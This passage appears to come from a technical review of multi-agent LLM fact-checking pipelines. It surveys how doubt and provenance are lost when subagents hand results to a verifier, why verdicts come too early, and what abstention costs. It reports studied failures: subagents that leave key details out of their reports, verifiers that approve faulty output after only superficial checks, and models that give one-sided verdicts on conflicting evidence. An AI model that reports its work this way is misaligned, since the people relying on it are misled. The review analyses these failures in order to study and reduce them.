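Their examples come from invented patient records. In the example of a wrong answer, the question was when a man was first diagnosed with heart disease. The summary gave October 1995 and connected the diagnosis with a kidney biopsy, but his records listed a heart attack in 1989. Another question was about a heart procedure the same man had in May 1995. The summary described a 2020 hospital stay and left out the procedure, which the records mentioned only under "Other Diagnoses". In the example of missing details, the question was where a woman's cancer had spread. The summary named some sites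 and then referred to "multiple metastases", omitting the lungs, liver, heart, muscles and bone.

A verifier can easily see that a summary has no answer and ask again, but a wrong date or an incomplete list looks like an ordinary finding, and these two categories make up two thirds of the errors. A strong verifier might catch some of them, since a kidney biopsy is an odd time to diagnose heart disease, and "multiple metastases" should prompt a follow-up question. In the first example, though, the predictor repeated October 1995.

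He et al. also tried follow-up questions by having a 405-billion-parameter Llama model query a 3-billion-parameter one over three turns. The second turn increased the estimated information in the summaries, but the third added nothing.

The revenue claim is also an incomplete report, because it leaves out the footnote. This omission is harder to notice than the one in the cancer example, because "2025 revenue was $448 million" has no vague phrase to prompt the verifier to check further.

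### A research system that lost little

A test on open-ended research shows that a system can compress its sources heavily without producing worse reports. He et al. used 20 research tasks from the DeepResearch Bench collection and ran each set-up five times. For each task, the large model planned eight searches and wrote a question for each one. Small Qwen models read the results in parallel and sent back extracts, and the large model used these to write the final report.

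With GPT-4o as the large model and a 14-billion-parameter model as the reader, the final reports scored 2.3% higher than when GPT-4o received the search results directly, and using GPT-4o cost 28.1% as much. A 3-billion-parameter reader kept 99% of the baseline score at 26% of the cost. These costs exclude a fixed 12 cents per task for web searches.

The paper calls this accuracy, but the score covers comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well the report follows instructions, none of which directly measures whether the statements are true. A polished report that repeated the $448 million figure could score as well as one that found the restatement. The test therefore supports using small readers for research summaries, but a developer of a fact-checker would want the same comparison scored on correct verdicts.

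### What a bare verdict leaves out

The compressors wrote summaries, but many pipelines ask a subagent for even less, only a label. A small calculation shows how this can affect the evidence.

Suppose a subagent is checking whether the Ohio plant was the main cause of the rise in revenue. It finds three independent passages. A letter to shareholders and an article in a trade magazine both credit the plant, while a table of sales by factory shows that Ohio contributed little. The strength of each passage is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the passage would be if the subclaim were true than if it were false. Say the letter and the article have ratios of 4 and the table has a ratio of 1/10. If the odds were even beforehand, they become

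1 × 4 × 4 × 1/10 = 1.6 to 1

This is a probability of 1.6/2.6, or about 62%. The evidence slightly favours the subclaim, so the subagent reports "supported".

The verifier sees only the subagent's verdict, "supported". Suppose the subagent gives this verdict to 85% of true subclaims and 15% of false ones. The verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, so if the subclaim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the verifier should now give it an 85% probability of being true.

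If half of all subclaims are true, 85% is the correct average for everything the subagent marks as supported, and 62% is correct for this subclaim. The verdict alone gives weak and strong cases the same label. If all three passages had ratios of 4, the odds would be 64 to 1, or about 98%, but the verifier would still estimate 85%.

The difference can change the final verdict. If the verifier accepts anything above 80%, it will pass this subclaim when it should have asked for more evidence. If another subagent then finds an independent passage with a ratio of 1/2, combining it with the original three passages gives odds of 0.8 to 1, or 44%, so the subclaim is more likely false than true, while combining it with the bare verdict gives odds of 2.8 to 1, or 74%.

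Sending the odds would avoid this problem. If the subagent has judged the ratios correctly, "1.6 to 1" contains everything in the three passages that bears on the subclaim, and the data processing inequality becomes an equality. For much the same reason, when several subagents have checked the same thing, passing on the vote counts preserves more information than passing on only the majority verdict. In practice a small model's estimates will be rough, but even a rough distinction between 62% and 98% is useful.

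A single number still isn't enough if the passages turn out not to be independent. If the trade magazine copied its account from the letter to shareholders, the article adds no evidence, and the odds fall to 4 × 1/10 = 0.4 to 1, about 29%. A verifier that has only "1.6 to 1" can't make this correction. It needs a list of the passages, with the origin and strength of each. The record of origins is called provenance.

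### How doubts disappear at a handoff

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss more generally. A model may be uncertain between several options, but a handoff usually requires a single search query, answer or label. The next model receives that result without the uncertainty behind it. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering, because a doubtful choice now looks like an established one.

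In their numerical example, a model chooses between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, and in another 36%, 34% and 30%. The entropy is about 0.3 bits in the first case and 1.58 in the second, almost the maximum for three options. The model sends the same query both times, so no calculation on the query alone can distinguish the two cases. The next model can still examine the query and decide that it looks poor, but that is a new estimate of the risk and doesn't recover the first model's doubt.

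In one of their illustrations, which resembles a fact-check, the question is where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the model passes on only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. Both statements are defensible, but the next model receives no sign that the question was ambiguous.

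As a remedy, Shi and colleagues propose attaching a signal taken from the first model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it produces its text. They tested whether such a signal preserves doubt. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one page, using web search. It answered each question 20 times. Answers that varied widely in meaning counted as high uncertainty. A second component then tried to identify the uncertain cases from four kinds of handoff:

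| What the second component received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and a signal from the hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the chance that the component ranks a random uncertain case above a random confident one, so guessing gives 0.5. It is the better column to use here. About 79% of the 600 questions for which Shi and colleagues give a breakdown counted as highly uncertain. If the comparison used similar labels, a component that always answered "uncertain" would be about as accurate as the one with the written description.

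Using one small model, Shi and colleagues tested whether the remedy detects uncertainty, but not whether it improves final answers. They also report that uncertainty signals made several models less overconfident, but do not explain how they ran that comparison.

To use this signal in a fact-checker, a developer needs access to the subagent's internals and a verifier that can use them, which rules out many commercial models. Another limit is that the labels measure how much the answers varied, not whether they were correct, so a subagent that misses the footnote all 20 times and always answers $448 million would count as certain.

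For most developers, the written description is the more useful result. It improved AUROC from 0.618 to 0.785 and any model can read it, although a small model's description may be unreliable on harder material.

### Keeping doubts and sources attached

A subagent's stated uncertainty can mislead the verifier if the report omits what the uncertainty is about. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) identifies this as a risk when one model acts on another's estimate. Suppose a subagent is 90% sure that it copied the revenue figure correctly, but reports only "$448 million, confidence 90%". The verifier may take this as the probability that revenue really was $448 million, even though the subagent never assessed whether a later note changes the figure.

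Provenance is also easily lost, because a summary can merge two passages into one sentence and cite only one of them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what such systems do, notes that many current methods attach sources to a whole answer or step, even though one answer may mix supported and unsupported claims. The survey considers it an unsolved problem to reliably trace single claims through long chains of paraphrase, summary and reuse.

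Reports can also leave out reasons to distrust a source. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that weaker subagents' reports mentioned signs that a record was unreliable in only 96 of 180 cases. When the stronger model read the record itself, it mentioned them in all 180. Wang and Mannby caution that their analysis shows only an association between these omissions and errors.

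### Choosing what a report contains

A developer can ask for anything from a single word to the source itself. For the subclaim that 2025 revenue was $448 million, the verifier might receive any of these:

| Format | Example | What the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Supported" | Almost nothing |
| Summary | "The annual report gives 2025 revenue of $448 million, up from $400 million" | The arithmetic, and agreement with other reports |
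| Quotation with location | "Revenue (note 7): 448", main table, page 52 | Also whether those words are on that page, and whether note 7 is missing |
| Access to the source | The annual report | Also the note itself, if the verifier opens it |

No experiment seems to compare all four on the same claims, so a choice between them has to rest on partial evidence.

A bare verdict is the shortest kind of report and loses the most information. It also doesn't show the verifier which subclaims most need rechecking. If the verifier has to treat every "supported" as 85% likely to be correct, it has no reason to recheck one subclaim before another. Even a rough estimate for each subclaim would let it accept one at 98% and recheck one at 62%.

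Summaries preserve more, but asking for longer ones may not help. He et al. told compressors to write three, six or nine sentences, and accuracy barely changed. A longer summary may add background but still omit the detail that matters. Asking a specific question, such as whether any note restates the figure, would probably help more.

An ordinary program can compare a quotation with the page and catch invented wording without another model. A quotation can also preserve details that a summary would drop, such as "note 7" beside the revenue figure. But the subagent still chooses what to quote. If it quotes the table exactly but never opens the note, the report passes the program's check even though the claim is false. Instructing the subagent to include every note attached to a quoted figure would cover this case, but not a restatement in a separate document.

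Developers can also put these items in a fixed record with separate fields for the claim, its status, the source and the evidence. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared such records with plain text. They used claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that the dataset's evidence neither supports nor refutes. Five models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, had to write a concise "verified" summary of a claim for the next model without receiving new evidence.

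After one handoff, 74.7% of the plain-text summaries kept the original claim's meaning, about 10% added something to it, and about 10% contradicted it. With a record of the claim's status, source, evidence and history, 98.1% kept the meaning. The gap widened over further handoffs. The models returned all four fields correctly in 90.5% of cases, so about one record in ten had an error even though the task was mostly copying.

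The difference is large, but Cao and Dou changed two things at once. The record supplied the provenance and also gave the models a separate field for the claim, which may have encouraged them to copy the claim instead of rewriting it. A record with a claim field and no provenance would have separated the two effects. The models also had no long source to read, so the test measures how well a record preserves a statement that a subagent already has, but not whether a subagent would find the footnote.

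The verifier can find something the subagent overlooked only if it has direct access to the source. Reading everything would defeat the purpose of using subagents, but the verifier can open selected pages. At the GPT-4o price that He and colleagues used, $2.50 per million input tokens, reading a 120,000-token filing costs 30 cents, and reading one twentieth of it costs 1.5 cents. Keeping the source available also helps when a system has to update its notes. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) traced most of the loss over successive handoffs to summaries of earlier summaries, and writing each summary from the original record removed that part of the loss.

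It is hard for the verifier to decide which pages to open. An estimate of 62% or a "Note 7" beside a figure is a good reason to spend another 1.5 cents, but a fluent summary of the main table gives the verifier no such reason. A developer who relies on selective reading would therefore also need to have the verifier open some sources at random, including those behind reports that look complete.

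## Verdicts given before the evidence is complete

Even if a subagent would eventually find the footnote, the pipeline may give its verdict first. In the revenue example, the main table on page 52 gives $448 million, but note 7 on page 83 restates it. The figure looks right until a subagent reads note 7, so the pipeline may accept it and stop reading before then.

### How a pipeline decides too early

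A developer can cause early verdicts by asking subagents for verdicts instead of findings. A subagent that only has to say whether 2025 revenue was $448 million can answer at page 52 and stop. If it has to list every figure for 2025 revenue, with the page and any notes, it must go through the whole document. A verdict also doesn't show how far the subagent read, because "supported" after 52 pages looks the same as "supported" after 100. In a chunked system like Minions, the subagent with page 52 never receives page 83, so any verdict it gives rests on incomplete evidence, and it can properly report only what its own pages contain.

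The verifier's question can also suggest the answer. "Confirm that 2025 revenue was $448 million" encourages the subagent to search for "448", which leads to page 52 but not to page 83, where the figure is 436. "What was 2025 revenue, and does any note change it?" is hardly longer and gives the subagent a reason to open note 7. The open question may bring back more irrelevant material for the verifier to read.

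The verifier may also use a stopping rule that ends the search once a claim seems likely enough to be true. This saves money on easy claims, but the rule only works if the verifier counts its evidence correctly.

### A stopping rule that ends the search too soon

Suppose the verifier accepts a subclaim once its probability reaches 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. It starts from even odds on the $448 million. One subagent reports the figure from the main table, and another reports it from a press release. Each report on its own has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the verifier multiplies them:

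1 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 16/17 = 94%

This passes the threshold, and the search ends. But the company copied the press release from the table, so both reports come from one source and the second adds no evidence. The correct odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. At 80% the verifier would have kept looking, and the notes to the accounts would have been an obvious next place to look.

Suppose a report of note 7 has a ratio of 1/50. The correct odds then fall to 4 × 1/50 = 0.08 to 1, a probability of about 7%. With the double counting, they fall to 16 × 1/50 = 0.32 to 1, or about 24%. The verifier would reject the subclaim either way, so counting the table twice would have done little harm if the search had continued.

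Sources often overlap only in part. If the second report multiplies the odds by r, where r is 1 for a copy and 4 for an independent source, the verifier should stop only if 4r is at least 9, so r must be at least 2.25. A common mistake is to count repeated samples as independent sources. If three subagents read the same page and agree, this mistake gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98%. Their agreement makes it less likely that a subagent misread the page, but it isn't evidence that the page is right.

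Stopping early is not a mistake in itself. If the odds are correct, at least nine in ten of the subclaims accepted at a 90% threshold are true, whatever order the subagents read in. Some will be refuted by an unread footnote, but no more often than the odds imply. In the example, one in 17 such acceptances should be wrong by the verifier's odds, but one in five actually is. A developer can keep the stopping rule and count each source once, though this requires reports that include the source of their evidence.

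### Signs of commitment inside a model

It would help to detect, before a model gives a verdict, that it has already settled on an answer. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in hidden states. They measured "representational commitment", which means that repeated runs on the same question have reached similar hidden states by the same step. They did not measure the harmful case, "premature commitment", in which settling early prevents a useful revision.

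A Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each, using search tools. At each step, Mehta and Datta measured the average similarity between the hidden states of every pair of runs on the same question. Questions with more similar hidden states at the fourth step tended to have runs of more similar length. The correlation between similarity and variation in length was −0.35 over 94 questions, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The same pattern appeared in two other models and, more strongly, on a second set of questions.

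Overlap between the texts the runs retrieved explains much of this more simply. It predicted the variation better than the hidden states did (correlation −0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states added nothing measurable. Runs that have read the same pages tend to have similar hidden states and to behave similarly afterwards. The original correlation also came from the easy questions (−0.57) and was absent on the hard ones (−0.02).

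The bigger problem for a fact-checker is that stable runs can be wrong. Average similarity was 0.903 on questions the model usually got right and 0.932 on questions where it mostly gave the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. However, some of those "wrong" answers may have been right. The marking used to form these groups counted 23 questions as wrong in all ten runs. In a later experiment with the same model, also on 100 HotpotQA questions, accuracy was 92.3% under more lenient marking, so at most seven questions could have been wrong in every run.

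In that later experiment, Mehta and Datta told the model at the third step to commit to a strategy. The length of its runs varied 28% less than with a neutral instruction of equal length. It varied only 15% less than with no added instruction, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction. Accuracy did not improve, at 90.8% with the instruction to commit and 92.3% with no added instruction.

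A developer could still use the measure to find unstable questions and gather more evidence on them. Three partial runs were enough to predict which questions would vary, with an AUROC of 0.81. But if every run stops after reading page 52, the answer of $448 million will appear stable.

### One-sided verdicts with both sides present

Having all the evidence does not guarantee that the verdict reflects it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested this on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset whose labels include "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence". Xu gave models 150 claims labeled "conflicting evidence", with all the evidence the annotators had collected, so no search could end too soon. A "cherry-pick override" is a verdict of supported or refuted on one of these claims.

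A panel of three models, deciding by majority vote, made this error on 28 of the 150 claims, or 18.7%. Xu also tested four newer models individually. The rates were 21.3% for Mistral Small 4, 29.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 30.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 48.0% for gpt-oss-120b. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but included a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel chose "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

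These rates come from a prompt that pushed the models towards the conflicting label, with a detailed definition and three worked examples. When Xu only named the four labels and explained each in a few words, the four newer models each gave one-sided verdicts on 59% to 64% of the claims.

A claim with insufficient evidence is the closest match to an unread footnote. The panel gave a one-sided verdict on 6 of 35 such claims (17%), and the newer models did so on 9% to 29%. These figures are rough because there were only 35 claims, but they suggest that models underuse both labels that leave a claim undecided, not just the one for conflicting evidence.

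The models could often find the conflict when asked about it. In a separate request, Xu asked each model whether the evidence contained both important support and important refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. The other two models' answers were too unreliable to use. These results suggest that a model that is better at finding conflicting evidence might still make these errors, although finding a conflict when asked does not prove that a model took it into account when giving its verdict.

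The labels are uncertain. Two people independently reviewed 20 claims to decide which should keep a conflicting verdict. One chose three and the other chose two, with none in common. Some of the one-sided verdicts may therefore be reasonable readings of the evidence, and the rates are best read as rates of disagreement with AVeriTeC's labels.

Xu then tried several fixes on the panel. The veto in the table comes from a separate model call that splits the claim into parts and flags any part with evidence both for and against it.

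| Rule for the panel | One-sided verdicts on 150 conflicting claims | Correct verdicts on 100 supported or refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any model votes for it | 10.0% | 67% |
| Decide only at 90% confidence or more | 10.7% | 65% |
| Veto | 10.0% | 65% |
| Veto, and at least 85% confidence | 8.7% | 64% |
| Veto, and at least 90% confidence | 6.0% | 56% |

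A confidence threshold does not solve the problem, because 16 of the panel's 28 one-sided verdicts had at least 90% confidence. Voting also hid some useful dissent. In 13 of the 27 cases with three usable votes, two models outvoted a third that had declined to take a side.

The strictest rule in the table prevents 19 of the 28 one-sided verdicts but loses 22 of the 78 correct ones. This trade-off would be much worse on a typical mix of claims, because Xu deliberately included many conflicting ones. In AVeriTeC's development set, only 38 of 500 claims are labeled conflicting, while 427 are labeled supported or refuted. If the same rates held there, the strictest rule would prevent about five one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims and perhaps another five on claims with too little evidence. It would also withhold or relabel about 94 correct verdicts.

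Another fix was to have each of the newer models list the evidence for and against the claim before deciding. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of one-sided verdicts fell from 29% to 18%, but the share of supported or refuted claims it wrongly called conflicting rose from 9% to 20%. In total, the change prevented 17 of this model's one-sided verdicts and added 11 false conflicts. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of one-sided verdicts fell from 30% to 22% and gpt-oss-120b's from 48% to 39%, without a clear rise in false conflicts. Mistral Small 4 did not improve.

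### Rules fixed in advance

A developer can specify what evidence is sufficient before any checking starts, instead of letting the model decide. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) does this with rules that list which combinations of checks justify each conclusion. A separate program records the results and rejects any conclusion that lacks a complete combination. For the revenue claim, the rule might require the figure from the main table, the text of every note attached to it, and a search for later restatements. Under this rule, a subagent that had read only page 52 could not get $448 million accepted.

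Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. Each task had three possible conclusions of increasing strength. A conclusion was unjustified if the records did not support it, and premature if the system had not completed the required checks, even if it was true. The score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards the strongest true conclusion. The highest achievable score on these tasks was 59.2, because in many of them the records did not support the strongest conclusion.

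| System | Unjustified | Premature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tool-using model | 13.0% | 56.9% | 17.9 |
| Same model, shown the rules and its own results | 26.7% | 28.3% | 38.0 |
| PRIME, refusing conclusions only | 0% | 0% | 30.1 |
| PRIME, also suggesting the next check | 0% | 0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME, also running remaining checks itself | 0% | 0% | 59.2 |
| HESP, adapted to these tasks | 0% | 11.7% | 59.2 |

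Showing the model the rules did not make it follow them. It reported 67 conclusions even though its own record contained a failed check on every route to them. It stopped early less often than the basic model but was wrong more often, partly because it reached a conclusion on far more tasks.

About three quarters of the basic model's premature conclusions were still true. HESP, which has its own rule for when to stop gathering evidence, concluded too early but reported nothing false on 11.7% of tasks. HESP's score falls from 59.2 to 49.0 if only conclusions with completed checks count.

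PRIME's 0% was certain before the experiment began, because PRIME was marked against its own rules and ordinary code read the records without error. The program guarantees only that a conclusion follows from the rules and the recorded results. The conclusion is true only if the rules are right and the results are accurate. To guarantee that PRIME also reaches the strongest justified conclusion, Khosravi and Huo assume that it can identify where to look and has enough budget left for all the relevant checks.

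Those conditions are hard for a fact-checker to meet because its subagents have to interpret text. On 240 tasks where a model judged some of the evidence, PRIME reported unjustified conclusions on 4.6% and the model without PRIME did so on 4.2%. Requiring a second, agreeing judgment reduced the rate to 0.8%, but added 1.2 model calls per task and slightly lowered the score. PRIME's suggestions contributed to the errors on these tasks because they led to more checks, which gave the model more chances to record a wrong judgment.

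Wrong rules also cause errors. Khosravi and Huo had a model write rules from a US regulation on reporting clinical-trial results and compared the conclusions with an independent tracker. On 600 registrations, PRIME with all checks run had an unsupported-conclusion rate of 3.2%, while the unrestricted model had none. PRIME reached stronger conclusions and scored 47.7 against 31.2, but the rules left out some deadline extensions. A fact-checking rule that omitted restatements in separate documents would fail in the same way.

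When PRIME only refused conclusions, it scored 30.1, below the unrestricted model's 38.0, because the model often gave a weaker conclusion and stopped. A developer who adds a gate that refuses conclusions should also have the system continue with the missing checks.

### Checking evidence before accepting a verdict

Fixed rules require someone to know in advance how much evidence is enough. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system for grading the work of AI assistants that leaves more to the model. An investigator model gathers evidence and states each finding with its location. A separate component opens that location and checks the finding. It uses a program to compare exact values and sends interpretations to a model that is given only the finding and the passage. The investigator then proposes a verdict, which the system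 accepts only if the confirmed findings are enough to support it.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 2,586 criteria from 100 assistant tasks that people had already graded. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron detected unmet criteria with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best rival, and cost 23% less. In a smaller test of 860 criteria, removing the check on findings lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Removing access to the record of what the assistant had done lowered F1 by 0.15. Access to that record therefore mattered much more than checking each finding, at least with a model this strong.

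Sauron treats a criterion as unmet if it runs out of budget before deciding. In fact-checking, this would turn "not enough evidence" into "refuted". But running out of budget caused few of Sauron's 65 disagreements with the human graders. In 48 of the 65, Sauron interpreted the criterion more strictly than the graders did.

The same source check could confirm that page 52 gives $448 million, but it would not open note 7 unless the investigator cited the note or the system decided that the table was not enough. Adding a rule that subagents must read every attached note would address the missed notes, and the source check would catch some misreadings.

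*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design that addresses leading questions. One model writes the requirements for a task without seeing the answer under review or its accompanying explanation. Another model extracts the claims before any check has run, so the results can't influence what the system tests. For the revenue claim, the system would decide how to establish the company's annual revenue before showing any subagent the $448 million figure.

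Sun and colleagues compared their system with a score-based one built on the same model, using 36 programming tasks in which some attempts had passed and others had failed. Their system picked a passing attempt on 30 tasks and the score-based system on 24. The two systems differ in many ways, so the result does not show how much of the difference came from withholding the answer.

### Revising an early belief

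An early verdict would be a less serious problem if the verifier reliably revised it when new evidence arrived. *CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar situation with twelve models, each managing the same fixed team of subagents. The benchmark has 258 rounds across 41 scenarios. Before 44 of the rounds, new or replacement files arrive that change later answers.

The managers sometimes kept beliefs that the new files contradicted. Some moved on to the next question without correcting earlier work, and others added the update to their context but did not recheck their earlier conclusions. In one case, a manager acknowledged a pending correction in conversation but never put it in the document it was preparing.

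Xiong and colleagues describe this failure to revise as recurring but do not give a rate for it. Readers can't infer the rate from the overall results either. The best manager, Claude Fable 5, passed 74.4% of all rounds, but that figure combines rounds with and without updates and includes many other kinds of error.

In the revenue example, the verifier might accept $448 million in the first round and calculate growth of 12%. If a subagent reports the restatement in the second round, the verifier has to correct both the revenue and the growth rate. A record of which conclusions depend on which reports would make the growth rate correction harder to miss.

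### The cost of waiting

A verifier that keeps waiting, or abstains whenever it has a doubt, also misses verdicts it could have gotten right. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) compared a fact-checker that could answer "uncertain" with one that searched the web and always decided. Both used GPT-5.4 on the same 95 claims.

| System | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
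|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, always decides | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Allowed to abstain | 87 | 2 | 6 |

Both systems were right on about 98% of the claims they decided, so abstaining did not make the remaining verdicts more accurate. The search system judged at least four of the six undecided claims correctly, because it made only two errors in total. Yang points out that five of the six abstentions involved evidence from web pages, news or forums, which the system rated as less reliable. Abstaining may still have been reasonable. The test is also small, and easy enough that the same model got 96.8% right without search.

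Whether to abstain depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a wrong verdict costs k times as much as an abstention and a correct verdict costs nothing. If the verifier gives its preferred verdict a probability p of being right, deciding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × k and abstaining has a cost of 1. Deciding is cheaper when

p > 1 − 1/k

A 90% confidence threshold therefore suits a developer for whom an error is ten times as bad as an abstention. If an error is only three times as bad, the threshold should be 67%, and a verifier that is 80% confident should give a verdict.

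The verifier can also read more before it decides or abstains. At the GPT-4o price used earlier, reading a twentieth of a filing costs about 1.5 cents. With the revenue figure at 80% and note 7 still unread, spending that is probably better than giving an immediate verdict or requesting human review.

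## Why a stronger verifier and agreeing subagents still miss errors

A developer whose pipeline gives wrong verdicts can replace the verifier with a stronger model or have several subagents check each subclaim. A stronger verifier helps when something in the reports looks wrong, and extra subagents help when their mistakes are independent. Neither measure catches the missing footnote in the revenue example, because a report without it looks complete and every subagent that stops at the main table omits it.

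### What a verifier can see in a report

A verifier can catch some errors just by reading the subagents' reports. If a subagent writes that revenue rose 15%, from $400 million to $448 million, the verifier can calculate that the rise was 12%. If one subagent reports $448 million and another $436 million, the verifier can detect the conflict and investigate it. A stronger model is usually better at arithmetic and at comparing reports, so it should catch more of these errors.

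Other errors, such as a missed footnote, can't be detected from the report. If a subagent copies 3,140 employees as 3,410, the wrong number is still plausible and nothing in the report conflicts with it. When a report is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, its likelihood ratio is 1, and even a very capable verifier can't use it to tell whether the claim is true.

A developer can detect some invisible errors by asking for related figures. Suppose a subagent has to report revenue for both years and the growth rate printed in the filing. If it misreads $400 million as $410 million, the figures are inconsistent, because a rise to $448 million would be only 9%, not the printed 12%. This catches copying errors but not the missed footnote, because the three figures in the main table are consistent with each other even though two of them are out of date.

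### Superficial checks

Verifiers also pass errors that they could have caught. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven systems in which several models work together, mostly on programming, mathematics and general assistant tasks. They derived 14 types of failure from 150 records of runs, then used a model to label more than 1,600 records. One group in their taxonomy, MAST, covers failures of verification.

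*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to automated investigations, puts this group at 23.5% of all failures. Missing or incomplete checks account for 8.2%, checks that approved faulty output for 9.1%, and runs that stopped too early for 6.2%. These are shares of failures, so they don't measure the fraction of errors that a verifier misses.

Many of the checks were superficial. Verifiers tested whether a program compiled or whether placeholder comments remained, but not whether the program did what the user had asked. The blog post *multi agent systems fail like organizations* cites the paper's example of a generated chess program that passed such checks but was unusable. A fact-checking verifier makes the same mistake if it confirms that a report has a quotation and a page number but doesn't check whether the quotation settles the claim.

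*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies these failures in more detail, for teams in which each agent has information the others lack. One type is "filing on unchecked corroboration", which in the revenue example would mean accepting $448 million because a second subagent agreed, without checking whether both had read the same table. Another is "detection without consequence", which would apply if the verifier noticed "note 7" beside the figure but passed the claim anyway. A stronger model could still make both mistakes if nothing in the pipeline requires it to act on what it finds.

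### A test on fixed evidence

When a working pipeline gives a wrong verdict, it is hard to tell whether the error came from the search, the reading or the final judgment. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed the search by giving every system the same packet of passages, usually eight, for each of 300 claims from AVeriTeC. Each packet mixed the answers that human annotators had collected for the claim with similar-looking answers written for other claims.

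Four models served as single judges: two sizes of Qwen 3.5 (9 and 27 billion parameters), Gemma 4 (31 billion) and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (nominally 30 billion). Each read the packet once and chose one of the four verdicts. In the vote of five, the 9-billion-parameter (9B) Qwen model judged each claim five times, each time with the passages in a different order, and the majority verdict was final.

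The researchers also tested a procedure they call a Tribunal. Two proposers put forward quotations for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations exist. An auditor then reads each quotation without seeing the proposer's interpretation. If the auditor interprets it the same way, the program admits the finding. The program derives the verdict from the admitted findings, and the Tribunal abstains if there are none. The proposers correspond roughly to subagents and the auditor to a verifier, although all of them could read the whole packet.

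In the table, a decided verdict is any verdict other than "not enough evidence". The last row uses the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the 9B judge's verdict everywhere else.

| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Decided verdicts | Share of those correct | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 9B judge | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
| Qwen 27B judge | 156 | 146 | 81% | 3,824 |
| Gemma 31B judge | 157 | 159 | 76% | 3,909 |
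| Nemotron 30B judge | 99 | 79 | 72% | 3,585 |
| Vote of five, Qwen 9B | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |
| Qwen 9B judge with Tribunal verdicts | 195 | – | – | about 21,000 |

The larger Qwen judge scored ten percentage points below the smaller one (95% interval 4.7 to 15.3). The vote of five gained only 3.3 points over the single 9B judge and used five times the tokens. Using the Tribunal's verdicts as replacements gained only 3.0 points and used slightly more tokens, and the interval for this gain starts at zero. Reordering the passages alone changed whether the verdict was right on 8% of the claims.

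The 9B Tribunal corrected 16 of the judge's verdicts but also overturned seven that had been right. Across its six versions, the Tribunal overturned about 4–5% of the judge's correct verdicts, more than the 2% limit that Pavlíček and colleagues had set in advance.

### Abstention explains most of the gap

The 27B judge did worse than the 9B judge mainly because it answered "not enough evidence" more often, on 151 claims compared with 93. It recognised only 44 of the 105 supported claims, while the 9B judge recognised 72.

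One claim was that two named men had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The packet described the same incident and sentence but did not name the men. The 9B judge answered "supported". The 27B judge and Gemma answered "not enough evidence", which is arguably what the prompt required, because it asked for evidence of the whole claim. The annotators had accepted the passage as sufficient.

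Whether this caution is a fault depends on how much more harm a wrong verdict does than a needless abstention. Based on the published counts, the 27B judge gave 28 wrong decided verdicts and the 9B judge gave 50. But the 27B judge also wrongly answered "not enough evidence" on 113 claims, compared with 60 for the 9B judge. It therefore gave 22 fewer wrong verdicts but 53 more needless abstentions. If a wrong verdict does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless abstention, the 27B judge was better.

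The Tribunal on its own did worse for the same reason. It abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the 9B judge had gotten right. The program's own rules caused some of these abstentions. For example, one claim put tourism at 24% of Kenya's GDP, but the packet had three figures between 8% and 11%. The 9B, 27B and Gemma judges all refuted the claim. In one version of the Tribunal, both proposers quoted the three figures and the auditor agreed that they refuted it. But the program blocked the finding because a rule required the claim to state the period of any numerical comparison, and this claim didn't. All six versions of the Tribunal abstained on it.

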